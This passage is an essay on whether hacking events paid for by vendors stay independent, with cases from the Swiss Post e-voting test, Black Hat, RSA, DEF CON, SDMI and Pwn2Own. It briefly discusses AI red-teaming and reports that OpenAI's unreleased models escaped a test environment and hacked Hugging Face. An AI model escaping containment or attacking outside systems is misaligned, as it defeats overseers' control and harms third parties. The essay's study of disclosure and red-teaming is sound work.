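# Can vendor-sponsored hacking events stay independent of the vendors?

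## What does it mean for a hacking event to be independent of the vendor that pays for it?

Hacking events are conferences, contests and reward programmes at which security researchers attack computer systems or explain attacks they have already worked out. Companies pay for many of these events, and often the company that pays also makes the product under attack. The company learns about flaws its own engineers missed, and the researchers get money, equipment and some legal protection for work that could otherwise land them in court. But the company often writes the terms, and it may not want the public to hear how the attack went.

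The vendor is the company whose product or AI model researchers attack, and the sponsor is whoever gives the event money, prizes, equipment or access. Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, was both in 2019, when its new online voting system, built on software from the Barcelona company Scytl, underwent a public test. The federal and cantonal governments wanted the test before anyone voted with the system. For four weeks, people who registered could attack it for rewards. Swiss Post set and paid the rewards, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, while the state put CHF 250,000 towards the test. About 3,200 people took part and submitted 173 findings. Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed 16 of these, all minor, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019).

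Sarah Jamie Lewis, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira, who had stayed out of the test, made the embarrassing discovery. Federal law also obliged Swiss Post to publish the system's source code, and Swiss Post opened it to anyone who accepted an access agreement. The three refused the agreement and worked from a leaked copy, according to *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, from Lewis's research group, Open Privacy. They published their findings on 12 March, while the test was still running. The system was meant to produce a mathematical proof that nobody had tampered with the electronic ballot box. They showed that the proof was not conclusive, because someone with enough access could change votes without the check detecting it. After the test closed, Swiss Post acknowledged three critical errors in the code and withheld the system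 from the votes of 19 May.

Swiss Post argued in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and the help of several insiders, but it also admitted that someone had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) credited the find to testers "in the course of the public intrusion test". Lewis disputed this in *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, telling the news site of the security company PortSwigger that the team had avoided the official process because signing the contract would have been unethical when the public had a right to know. Both accounts are partly right, since there would probably have been no code to leak without the duty to publish, but the researchers had to get around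 the contract. The Chancellery itself told Swiss Post to revise the conditions of access on the day of the first disclosure.

### The bargain over disclosure

Lewis said she had refused a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information. The dispute over disclosure is older than paid hacking events. The mailing list Bugtraq had carried open discussion of security holes since 1993, and its users argued for full disclosure, which in its strict sense means publishing a flaw at once, without waiting for the vendor. Rauch (1999) presented the case for it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. The honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, so attackers may have been using it for months, and details tend to surface anyway while the vendor works on a repair. Rauch also applied the term to people who warned the vendor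 first, and noted that the list encouraged this. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, count the negotiation of full disclosure among the ways the hacker underground of the 1990s turned itself into a profession.

Vendors disagreed. After a year of destructive computer worms, Microsoft's Scott Culp complained in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that security researchers were giving criminals blueprints for attacks. Some independent experts agreed with him. Marcus Ranum, who had founded a security company, told a Black Hat audience that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies" (unskilled attackers who run other people's tools). ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quoted him when it reported that CERT, the incident-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, was moving to a middle position.

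That middle position became coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the vendor about a flaw and keeps quiet for a time, the vendor fixes it, and then the public learns of it. In a 2025 talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, the lawyer Kendra Albert concludes that disclosure won the dispute even though full disclosure went out of fashion, and argues that contracts imposing permanent silence now undo that compromise.

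The other two steps depend on the last one. A flaw in a product mostly harms the people who use it, so a vendor has little reason to spend money fixing one that is reported privately. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argued this in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. According to Schneier, vendors ignored private reports, then dismissed vague public warnings as theoretical, and began to fix flaws only when researchers published the details. On this view, coordinated disclosure works because the threat of publication is nearly as effective as publication itself. If researchers can't eventually publish, the vendor can keep the flaw secret and has no deadline for fixing it.

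Some evidence suggests that disclosure makes vendors patch sooner, though not all of it agrees. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates that disclosure raised the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment, if none had arrived yet, by nearly two and a half times. Project Zero (2019), the disclosure policy of a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, offers a before-and-after comparison. For more than a decade the team's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months or never came. The team then imposed a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws in time. Google's name surely helps, and a lone researcher's deadline is probably less effective. But Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and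 exploit development* summarises research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute on 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, which found that releasing attack code before a patch did not make companies act faster and gave criminals a head start. This is stronger evidence against full disclosure than against the bargain, which promises the vendor time before anything is published.

The main thing to check in any set of terms is therefore who sets the disclosure date. People call it "coordinated disclosure" whether the vendor or the researcher sets the date, but Project Zero's experience suggests that the two arrangements work very differently. How long the deadline should be is a separate question, and practice is changing. Project Zero still gives 90 days. Anthropic, in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets 30 days for serious flaws that it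 finds in other people's software and 45 for the rest, for reports from 1 January 2027. Neither policy suits elections well. In posts that Swiss Post reproduced in *Discussion about responsible disclosure definition*, Teague wrote that she would not sign a 90-day confidentiality deed less than 90 days before a vote.

### Five decisions

A hacking event has what can be called adversarial independence if participants are free in practice to look for, report and publish what the vendor would rather keep hidden. Sponsorship alone reveals little about whether an event allows this freedom. A better test is who makes five decisions. Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*, which Lewis's team protected their independence by refusing to sign, gives the vendor influence over nearly all of them.

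1. What do researchers attack? Under the agreement they had to follow the owners' own "trust assumptions", the list of people and machines that a tester must take to be honest. A flaw that matters only when one of those parties cheats would fall outside. The intrusion test had exclusions too, such as tricking staff with fake messages, and the Federal Chancellery conceded that some of the forbidden attacks corresponded to real risks.

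2. Who takes part? Only private individuals could register for the code, which shut out institutions and anyone acting as an employee. When Swiss Post repeated its intrusion test in 2026, it opened the system more deeply to 20 selected testers, according to Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*.

3. Which findings count? Swiss Post and Scytl decided "at their sole discretion" whether a reported flaw needed correction. Before the March disclosure, Scytl had also announced that it would answer only comments sent through the official channel, which left out everyone working from the leaked copy. In the 2019 test itself the state shared in confirming the findings, a real check on the vendor.

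4. What gets published, and when? Researchers could not publish until the owners had acknowledged their report, and then had to wait 45 days from the last message exchanged about it, or longer if the owners set a longer period. Each new message restarted the count. A further clause barred any action intended to harm the owners' reputation, and a vendor could read that to cover plain criticism.

5. What happens to the researcher afterwards? Breach of the 2019 terms ended access at once and without notice. In its later rules Swiss Post added a legal safe harbor, a promise (or in some places a law) that good-faith research will not bring a lawsuit or prosecution: it treats attacks that follow the programme rules as authorised access under the Swiss Penal Code. A technical safe harbor is a promise that good-faith research will not cost researchers their accounts, which matters most where the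 product runs only on the vendor's own servers.

The fourth decision, whether researchers can publish, matters most. If a vendor wrongly dismisses a finding, a researcher who is free to publish can let others judge it. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero routinely makes its technical report public, along with its own assessment. However, freedom to publish is much less useful to a researcher who never had access to the system.

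### Independence without hostility

Researchers can be independent of a vendor without disliking it. Project Zero's staff suggest patches, check the vendor's repairs and grant an extra 14 days when a fix is close. They also work for Google, which makes many of the products they examine, yet they still publicize its overdue flaws. In November 2026, five of the six flaws on the overdue list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* were in Google's own Pixel and Android products. Their independence is limited, however, because Google can extend the deadlines and had done so in 10 of 2,103 cases.

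A contract can bind a researcher who is hostile to the vendor as tightly as a friendly one. Lewis called the Swiss test a foolish publicity stunt and thought any government that went on trusting Scytl deserved intense suspicion. If she had accepted the agreement, she would have had the same opinion of the company but would have had to stay silent for at least 45 days. Taking the vendor's money doesn't settle whether a researcher is independent, either. Swiss Post later paid Open Privacy 2,500 francs as a share of a bounty for the flaws, after the team had published on its own terms.

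### Four kinds of event

At a conference with sponsors, speakers usually choose their own targets and do the work before they arrive. A sponsor that wants to influence them has to act through the organisers, who pick the talks and need the money.

Organisers of a contest against a product have much more to decide, because someone must set the targets, the permitted methods and what counts as a win. Examples include the Swiss intrusion test and Pwn2Own, where researchers demonstrate attacks on phones, printers and other devices for prizes.

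A standing bug bounty has no closing date and pays outsiders for reports of flaws, on terms the vendor sets. Swiss Post now runs one for its voting system, with rewards of up to €230,000. Many vendors hire a bounty platform to manage theirs, and *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few large firms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, act as intermediaries between researchers and clients. Some bounties are private, open only to invited researchers, and the vendor may want even their existence kept quiet.

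In an invited red-teaming exercise, the vendor or an organiser working with it chooses people to act as attackers. Red teaming an AI model means trying to draw out behaviour that the developer meant to prevent, and much of what turns up isn't a security hole in the traditional sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the wider term "flaw" for conditions that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A wider category gives the vendor more room to decide what counts. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme, and sends reports about objectionable content elsewhere. Of the 12 AI reporting channels surveyed in *FLARE-AI*, nine allowed public disclosure and three let the reporter stay anonymous.

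### When the sponsor is also the target

When a vendor sponsors an event where its own products are hacked, the organiser depends on money from the company that a good result will hurt. A bank that pays for a conference's coffee wants goodwill and perhaps some recruits, and has no particular stake in a talk about printers. If a printer company is also a sponsor, it is the only one with both a reason to soften that talk and money to withdraw.

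Organisers seek the involvement of vendors whose products are being attacked because it has real advantages. Meta co-sponsored Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2025, and the top prize for an attack on its messaging service WhatsApp rose to $1 million. *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target* (Childs, 2025) explains that the organisers had offered $300,000 the year before and nobody had tried. The larger prize attracted an entry, but the organiser's running record, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025), notes only that Team Z3 withdrew it.

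The organisers said that the researcher did not think the attack was ready to show publicly and would disclose the findings privately, first to them and then to Meta. SecurityWeek's *$1M WhatsApp Hack Flops* (2025) reports WhatsApp's account, which was that the team had no viable exploit and had handed over two low-risk bugs. WhatsApp may well be right, but the researcher told SecurityWeek that he had agreed with Meta and the organisers to keep everything private, partly to protect his identity, and that an NDA prevented him from sharing any details.

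## Have sponsors kept criticism off the stage at security conferences?

Conference speakers have already carried out the attack by the time they arrive, so a vendor that wants to keep it quiet has to stop the talk. In the best-known attempt, companies used an employment relationship and a lawsuit, and there is little sign that sponsorship mattered. Cases where a sponsor used its money to get a talk dropped are much harder to find. This may be because it rarely happens, or because organisers turn down awkward proposals, or researchers never submit them, and nobody hears about it.

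### Michael Lynn and Cisco, 2005

In July 2005, Michael Lynn was due to speak at Black Hat, a commercial security conference in Las Vegas, about the software that runs Cisco's routers. He worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company that researched software flaws. Cisco was the leading maker of routers, which pass data from link to link across the internet. Engineers had long believed that an outsider could use a common type of bug to crash a Cisco router but not to seize control of it. *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, a commentary published at the time by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explained that Lynn had found a way to seize control.

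The two companies cooperated at first. Cisco planned to join Lynn on stage, according to AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute* (2005), but late in the week before the conference Cisco and ISS changed their minds and tried to cancel the session. By then the printed conference book contained Lynn's material. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005) reported that Cisco forced the organisers to remove it, and workers tore the pages out by hand. Route Fifty's *Cisco and ISS' secrecy ploy is all too revealing* (2005) reported that 20 pages were removed, while InternetNews' *No Restraint at Black Hat* reported 10. The conference CDs also had to be replaced with new ones that left out the talk.

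The companies and Black Hat had agreed that Lynn would speak about something else. On Wednesday 27 July, the audience booed when offered a talk on internet telephony. Lynn told them that he was resigning from ISS and might face lawsuits, then gave the original talk, with a demonstration, to a ballroom of several hundred people. He finished by pointing them to his CV and asking for a job. *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (Schneier, 2005) collects his remarks from the day, including the complaint that "ISS and Cisco would rather the world be at risk, I guess".

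Within hours, Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat. Their joint suit alleged copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) and Route Fifty. A Cisco spokesman told InternetNews that the talk contained Cisco's intellectual property and that Lynn had obtained it illegally. The parties settled the next day. Lynn agreed never to repeat what he had presented and to return any Cisco source code he held, and he and the organisers accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the talk. In *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (2005), his lawyer, Granick, recalled that FBI agents turned up a few hours after she filed the settlement papers.

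ISS had the most direct control over Lynn because it employed him and could order him not to speak. He got around that order by resigning. Cisco did not employ him, so it worked through ISS and the organisers, who gave in over the printed pages but still became defendants. The injunction lasted longer than the other restraints because Lynn could not escape it by resigning. However, it came too late to keep the information secret, as copies of the presentation had already spread online.

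It is unclear whether Cisco also sponsored Black Hat that year, but it had strong enough means of opposing the talk without doing so. Neither a copyright claim nor an employer's instruction depends on sponsorship, and a conference that took no money from vendors would have faced the same lawsuit. The companies argued that disclosure was premature, but Cisco had known about similar bugs and had already patched at least one of them, which weakens the case for waiting.

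### The RSA Conference boycott, 2014

The RSA Conference in San Francisco had a much closer tie to the company under criticism. It shared a name with RSA, a maker of encryption products, and RSA's parent company, EMC, owned the conference. Dark Reading's *9 Security Experts Boycott RSA Conference* (2014) noted that the event was nonetheless independently run. More than 24,000 people attended in 2013.

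In December 2013 the news agency Reuters reported that RSA had taken $10 million from the US National Security Agency (NSA) under a secret contract. In return, RSA had allegedly made an NSA random number generator the default in its products. Encryption relies on numbers that outsiders can't guess, so anyone who could predict the generator's output might be able to read customers' private data. RSA replied that it had never hidden its relationship with the NSA and had never intended to weaken its products. TechRadar's *Security experts boycott conference over NSA interference* pointed out that RSA did not directly deny taking the money to use the generator.

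Josh Thomas of the security firm Atredis Partners cancelled his talk on 22 December, citing a "moral imperative". Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the Finnish company F-Secure, followed with an open letter to the heads of EMC and RSA. He had spoken at the RSA Conference eight times. eWeek's *RSA Show Boycott Spreads in Wake of NSA Allegations* quotes his prediction that neither the company nor the conference would suffer, and that other speakers would probably not cancel, since most of them were American. But Dark Reading counted at least nine withdrawals, and the San Francisco Bay Guardian later counted 13.

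The organisers did not try to keep the NSA affair off their stage. According to TechNewsWorld, they offered to let Hypponen change his title and talk about it, and they promised not to censor him. He called the approach "very reasonable" and thought about it for some time before turning it down. The offer suggests that the owner was not using the conference to protect RSA from criticism, but only weakly, because Hypponen was a well-known speaker who had already embarrassed the conference in public, and the organisers had much to gain by bringing him back. A little-known researcher who had proposed a talk on RSA's dealings with the NSA before the Reuters report might have been received differently.

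Many of the speakers who withdrew went to TrustyCon, a one-day rival event held nearby in the same week. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, organised it with the hacker conference DEF CON and the security firm iSec Partners. The EFF presented it as a platform for speakers who had lost trust in RSA. The organisers objected to RSA's conduct but accepted sponsorship from other companies, including the internet company Cloudflare. TrustyCon raised $20,000 for the EFF.

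The boycott had the side effect of reducing the criticism of RSA that the RSA Conference's paying audience heard. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, used his keynote to answer the allegations. ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that he argued media coverage had left out details that would clear the company. Several of the people best placed to dispute this from the stage had given up their slots. They had good reasons, and TrustyCon gave them somewhere else to speak.

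### What a sponsor gets for $115,000

Sponsors can also buy time on stage. Black Hat keeps these sessions apart from its main programme, at least formally. A review board selects the research talks, called Briefings, while Black Hat (2025) lists sponsored sessions separately. Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 peer-reviewed Briefings and more than 120 sponsored sessions for that year's event.

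Crown Sterling, a California start-up, paid $115,000 to be a gold sponsor of Black Hat in 2019. According to SecurityWeek, the package included an exhibition booth and a talk, in which the company described a supposed discovery about "quasi-prime numbers" and its implications for encryption. Nobody had reviewed the content. Cluley's *Company that was laughed off-stage sues Black Hat* describes heckling and booing as the chief executive, Robert Grant, spoke on 8 August, and reports that conference staff ejected some of the audience. Futurism's *Hackers Are Roasting a Terrible Sponsored Talk at Black Hat* reported that security experts kept mocking the talk afterwards, some calling the technology a scam, until its materials were removed from the conference website.

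Later that month Crown Sterling sued UBM, the firm that ran Black Hat, for breach of contract. Its complaint describes an encryption product meant to replace a widely used standard, and quotes Black Hat's description of itself as the world's leading information security event. Crown Sterling evidently thought its sponsorship had bought some of that standing. CyberScoop's *The company behind 'Time A.I.' is suing the company behind Black Hat* observed that the company wanted revenge on the researchers who had criticised it, but had sued the organiser instead.

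The sponsor faced loud criticism even though it had paid a six-figure sum. Staff removed hecklers, but a conference would probably do that during an unsponsored talk too. The lawsuit is more worrying, because if a sponsor can claim that hostile treatment breaches its contract, the organiser has a financial reason to control the audience, even if the claim has no merit. Separating paid sessions from reviewed ones also works only if the audience notices the difference. Someone who sees a speaker under a Black Hat logo may not know that the review board played no part in choosing the speaker.

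Organisers also give way to people who have not paid them. In the same year, Black Hat removed the US congressman Will Hurd as a keynote speaker after his selection caused what it called a polarizing political debate. Black Hat (2019) admitted that it had "misjudged the separation of technology and politics". A cancelled appearance at a sponsored event therefore does not by itself show that a sponsor was behind the cancellation.

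### A sponsor among the organisers

Observe, Hack, Make (OHM2013) was a hacker camp in the Netherlands, the seventh in a series with roots in the Dutch hacker scene of the late 1980s. OHM 2013 (2013) described it as a non-commercial event where every visitor was also a volunteer. Its main sponsor was Fox-IT, a Dutch security company.

*What's wrong with the kids these days?*, an essay posted in March 2013 to a mailing list for hackerspaces (community workshops for people interested in technology), attacked this arrangement. It alleged that Fox-IT employed half of the core organising team and amounted to an extension of the Dutch police. It also said that the company's founders had worked for the national forensics institute and the secret service, and that the company had developed a wiretapping tool. The essay is a polemic and gives only the critics' side. Still, the claim about the organising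 team matters more than the logo on the banner. A sponsor that employs organisers doesn't need to threaten to withdraw its money, because its own staff help decide who may take part and what goes on the programme. Those staff may act independently, but outsiders have no way to check.

A second quarrel broke out when people learned that the Dutch police planned to have their own "village", an area of the campsite run by one group. HITB's *Dispute over police presence at OHM hacker festival* reports that the chief coordinator, Koen Martens, resigned after concluding that it wasn't worth organising a camp for people who were doing their best to sabotage it. Critics had put enough pressure on the camp to drive out its coordinator, which suggests that the sponsor had not silenced them.

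Tor Project's *Recollections from OHM2013* describes a discussion in Berlin that April about whether critics should boycott the camp, organise a parallel event or take the camp over from the inside. They chose the last option and set up Noisy Square, one of roughly 130 registered villages. They could do this because anyone with a tent and some friends could create another stage, so controlling the central programme gave a sponsor much less power than it would at a conference with one review board. Nobody produced a talk that Fox-IT had blocked. The critics objected to the company's role in the community, and people who already distrusted it had little reason to wait for a blocked talk before objecting.

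### DEF CON's villages and its main stage

DEF CON, founded by Jeff Moss, takes place in Las Vegas just after Black Hat and is similarly decentralised. Its central programme included 99 main-stage talks in 2025, according to Conference Intel's *DEF CON 33*. The conference also has contests and villages, each village devoted to a subject such as cars, ships or AI. Separate groups run the villages, choose their own activities and can find their own sponsors. The AI red-teaming events, in which the public attacked commercial models, were outside the central programme.

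The arrangement keeps village sponsors at some distance from the people who choose the main talks. If a company pays for a village about ships, its most obvious influence is over that village. Speakers on the main stage do criticize large vendors' products. More than ten of the talks in 2025 covered weaknesses in Microsoft's products or ways to abuse them, and two members of Microsoft's own security response team gave one of these. Others covered products from Apple, Google and Dell.

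But that distance doesn't make the village itself independent. In *When counterculture and empire merge*, a critical account of the 2025 event, Poulson complains that the sponsored Maritime Hacking Village concentrated heavily on a potential conflict in Taiwan. Choosing a theme is one of the less visible ways to influence research. A sponsor that prefers one subject has not censored anyone, and researchers may still find real flaws, but they will look for them in the areas that interest the sponsor.

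Poulson also describes a protest at a main-stage conversation between Moss and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director who by then sat on OpenAI's board. Towards the end, the activist Jeremy Hammond called Nakasone a "war criminal" and shouted "Free Palestine!", and staff forcibly ejected him from the conference. Hammond had received a ten-year prison sentence for his part in hacking the private intelligence company Stratfor. By contrast, the University of South Florida's report on the event listed the session among the talks that stood out.

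This was probably not a case of a sponsor suppressing criticism. Hammond was attacking the general's military record and US support for Israel's war in Gaza, not the safety of OpenAI's products, and nothing in Poulson's account suggests that OpenAI had paid for the session. Staff at Black Hat had ejected Crown Sterling's hecklers too, and most conferences would remove someone who shouted at a speaker. But the session does show how the choice of format can limit criticism. A friendly conversation between the founder and a powerful guest has no slot for an opposing speaker, so anyone who objects has to ask a question, if the host takes any, or interrupt.

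### Talks about sponsors' own flaws in 2026

If sponsors routinely kept criticism off the stage, a conference programme should contain few talks about flaws in sponsors' products. Black Hat USA 2026 allows a rough check. Its top sponsors and partners included Cisco, a Titanium sponsor and Strategic Partner that had sued the conference 21 years earlier, and Google, also a Strategic Partner.

Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, a preview for the AI security company Straiker, put the number of Briefings at 121 and named 29 of them, chosen for their connection to AI. Two of the 29 concerned flaws in the products of a listed top sponsor or partner, and in both cases the company was Google:

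- Researchers from the Chinese company Tencent were to present a system that had found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android.
- Elad Meged of the security firm Novee was to present flaws in AI agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Novee advertised its talk widely. Its press release, published in IT Business Net's *Novee Researchers to Present Four Sessions across Black Hat USA* (2026), named the affected products and cited Google's assessment that the problems were "supply chain compromises", so Google had examined the findings before the conference. The talk did go ahead, since Arent took notes at it (*Black Hat USA 2026*, 2026).

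Two talks is a minimum, because the preview left out 92 Briefings and the sponsor list covers only the companies that paid most. Black Hat's *The Business Hall* advertised more than 400 exhibitors, some of which may have made products that other speakers attacked. Black Hat also published two versions of the sponsor list, one with the software company ServiceNow in the top tier and the other with the security company Armis in its place.

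Google is also an easy case. It employs Project Zero, so it could hardly complain about a public talk on Chrome without looking foolish. A harder test would be a talk criticising a product from a security company in the top sponsorship tier, such as Qualys or SentinelOne, because a flaw in a security product undermines the security the company sells. None of the 29 named talks does this, but that means little because Rousseau was picking out talks about AI, and the complete programme might well contain several talks of this kind.

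Sponsors also have reasons to want talks that criticise other companies. Many are security companies that win customers by showing how easily other products break. Palo Alto Networks was a Diamond sponsor in 2025, and in 2026 one of its researchers was due to present an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Zenity, a Global Partner in 2026, had speakers in two of the 29 Briefings that Rousseau named. The review board may simply have liked their proposals. But a programme can be full of attacks on famous products and still have too few on the companies that pay for the event, and counting critical talks without checking their targets would miss this.

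Vendors sometimes present their own failures at security conferences. In the talk that attracted the most attention in 2026, two technical leaders at OpenAI explained how the company's unreleased AI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whittaker (2026), in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*, called the talk fascinating and unusually easy to follow. It was candid, but OpenAI had already admitted the incident, and its own employees decided which parts of the story to tell.

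Sponsors may also have a commercial reason not to interfere much. When Black Hat invited companies to sponsor its 2027 event, it offered them "visibility and credibility" in front of more than 23,000 attendees. The credibility comes largely from the Briefings. If researchers began to suspect that sponsors could veto talks, the best of them would speak elsewhere and the sponsorship would lose much of its value. This reasoning is plausible, but it applies only to talks whose absence people would notice.

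When a talk is dropped before anyone proposes it, the public doesn't notice. The Lynn case is famous because Cisco and ISS changed their minds after the book had gone to the printer, which left torn pages, an angry audience and a court file. If ISS had objected two months earlier, it could have told Lynn not to submit the talk, and there might have been no story. The count of Briefings also leaves out talks that were never proposed. Two talks about Google's products show that criticism of a major partner can get through, but there is no public record of how many such talks researchers considered, proposed or withdrew, so the rate at which it gets through is unknown.

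Some researchers may hesitate to criticize vendors on stage. EFF sent staff attorneys to Black Hat again in 2026 and offered help to anyone with legal concerns about an upcoming talk. Such advice is confidential, so if a speaker then cuts a vendor's name or drops the talk, the audience will probably never know.

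## What happens when a vendor helps to set the rules of a hacking contest?

Organisers make most of the important decisions about a hacking contest before it starts. They choose the products and decide what counts as a win, and entrants agree in advance to what will happen to their findings. A vendor that helps to write those conditions can influence the result without interfering during the contest, so it seldom needs to silence anyone there.

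### Hack SDMI, 2000

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) challenged the public to break its new copy protection. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, had brought technology companies together to form SDMI the year before. SDMI wanted to hide watermarks in recordings, which a player could read as instructions about matters such as how many copies the owner could make. It asked outsiders to attack samples of several candidate technologies so that it could pick the best. The EFF called for a boycott because it feared that participants would expose themselves to lawsuits while helping to strengthen a system that restricted listeners, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*.

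A successful attack could earn $10,000, according to *EFF Files First Anti-DMCA Lawsuit*, but the technology news site Slashdot reported that researchers had to suppress their results to be eligible. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that defeated watermarks in the challenge and gave up the prize so it could publish. The team was one of only two groups to claim success, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*. A workshop on hiding information in digital files accepted the team's academic paper for April 2001.

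The researchers turned down the money but were still bound by the contest's terms, because participants had also clicked through an agreement. On 31 March 2001 Felten sent the paper to the chief executive of Verance, the company behind one of the watermarks. Verance threatened him six days later, and the RIAA and SDMI sent a letter on 9 April.

Matthew Oppenheim, who wrote the letter, was both an RIAA executive and the secretary of the SDMI Foundation. His argument depended on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids people to bypass copy protection or to spread the means of doing so. The agreement waived DMCA claims only for acts it expressly authorised, which included attacks on the samples during the challenge but not publication. Oppenheim (2001) concluded in the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)* that presenting the paper would breach the agreement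 and expose the team to action under the DMCA. The EFF maintained that the researchers had broken none of the terms. On Oppenheim's reading, though, a sponsor could invite people to attack its product and still treat an account of the attack as illegal because the terms did not mention publication.

Oppenheim had a reason to worry. Verance's watermark was already in use on DVD-Audio discs, so a published method might have helped people strip it from music on sale. But secrecy could offer only limited protection, because a second group had also claimed success and anyone with the samples could have tried. Oppenheim also complained that the team was acting "outside the peer review process established by the Public Challenge". Independent reviewers had recommended the paper to the workshop, but he apparently thought the sponsor's contest should take precedence.

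The letter put pressure on the organisers as well as on Felten. Oppenheim sent copies to the workshop's programme chair, to the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked, and to Princeton's chief lawyer. By 19 April the organisers were telling Felten that they feared a lawsuit. The paper came off the programme on 25 April, and the next day Felten (2001) read a statement in its place, blaming threats from the RIAA, SDMI and Verance. The RIAA then said that it had never intended to sue.

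In June the EFF sued on behalf of the team and USENIX, a computing association that had accepted the paper for its August security conference. The plaintiffs asked a federal judge to declare that publishing the paper was lawful and protected by the First Amendment. Seventeen scientists filed statements of support, according to the EFF's case archive, *Felten v RIAA*. The team presented the paper at the August conference, four months late. The judge later dismissed the suit, and no court ever decided whether Oppenheim had read the agreement correctly.

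### Pwn2Own and who gets the exploit

Dragos Ruiu started Pwn2Own in 2007 to protest Apple's claims about the security of its computers. Ruiu, who ran the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, offered Apple laptops to anyone who could break into them, and Apple had no part in setting the rules. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, put up cash for the attack.

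ZDI, part of the security company Trend Micro, now runs the contest. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own* (2025) describes the contest's growth from $10,000 prizes to more than $1 million per event. Vendors have also joined as co-sponsors. At the October 2025 contest in Cork, Ireland, Meta was a partner, alongside the storage device makers Synology and QNAP. Childs, who speaks for ZDI, credited the larger WhatsApp prize to the partnership with Meta and thanked the two storage companies for help setting up devices.

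The 2025 rules of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) require a successful contestant to immediately give ZDI the exploit, or working attack, and a paper explaining every flaw it uses. Both become the organiser's property, and the organiser passes the flaws and techniques to the affected vendors. Paganini (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* that vendors then have 90 days to release a fix before technical details become public. The organiser's staff must also withhold these details. One Trend Micro employee who took part in the disclosure meetings in Berlin wrote afterwards that the details would have to wait (Trend Micro, 2026).

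At Pwn2Own, someone other than the vendor sets the deadline for publication, whereas Swiss Post's 2019 agreement allowed the owners of the voting system to lengthen the wait. The audience also learns on the day that the product was hacked, though not how. But the researcher gives up ownership of the exploit and the paper to Trend Micro. The company uses them commercially, and Trend Micro (2026) explains that its security teams build protection for its own customers while the vendor is still working on a patch. The organiser is therefore independent of most vendors but has interests of its own.

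ZDI alone decides whether an entry has succeeded, and it can change the rules without notice. Vendors have less say, but a flaw must be new to them, and ZDI may cut the prize if a vendor produces evidence that it already knew about the flaw. This gives vendors some incentive to claim prior knowledge. Making that claim in public would be awkward, however, because the targets run the latest fully patched software, so the vendor would be admitting that it knew about the flaw and had not fixed it.

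Sponsorship did not protect the co-sponsors from embarrassment in 2025. The contest's largest payment, $100,000, went to a team that broke into a QNAP router and then a QNAP storage device, according to SecurityWeek's *Pwn2Own WhatsApp Hacker Says Exploit Privately Disclosed to Meta* (2025). One attack on Synology's equipment earned $50,000. In its post thanking QNAP for its support, Zero Day Initiative also listed three successful attacks on the same QNAP storage device on the final day.

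It is harder to tell whether co-sponsors influenced the scope, because the published rules do not show whether the organiser or a sponsor proposed each exclusion. The 2025 rules excluded flaws in optional add-ons for storage devices, as well as flaws in Meta's headsets and glasses that a tester could reproduce in ordinary Android. There are sensible reasons for both exclusions. For example, a contest about Meta's products should probably not pay for a general Android bug. Some restrictions on Synology's cameras also applied equally to cameras from Ubiquiti and Wyze, which were not co-sponsors.

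### Google walks out, 2012

The most public argument about Pwn2Own's terms came from Google, which wanted more disclosure. It had planned to sponsor the 2012 contest but withdrew when it learned that contestants could win without revealing everything they had used. An attack on a browser usually takes several steps. One flaw lets the attacker run code inside the browser, and another lets that code escape the sandbox, the closed-off area meant to contain it. Under the 2012 rules, a contestant could demonstrate the whole attack and keep the method of escape private.

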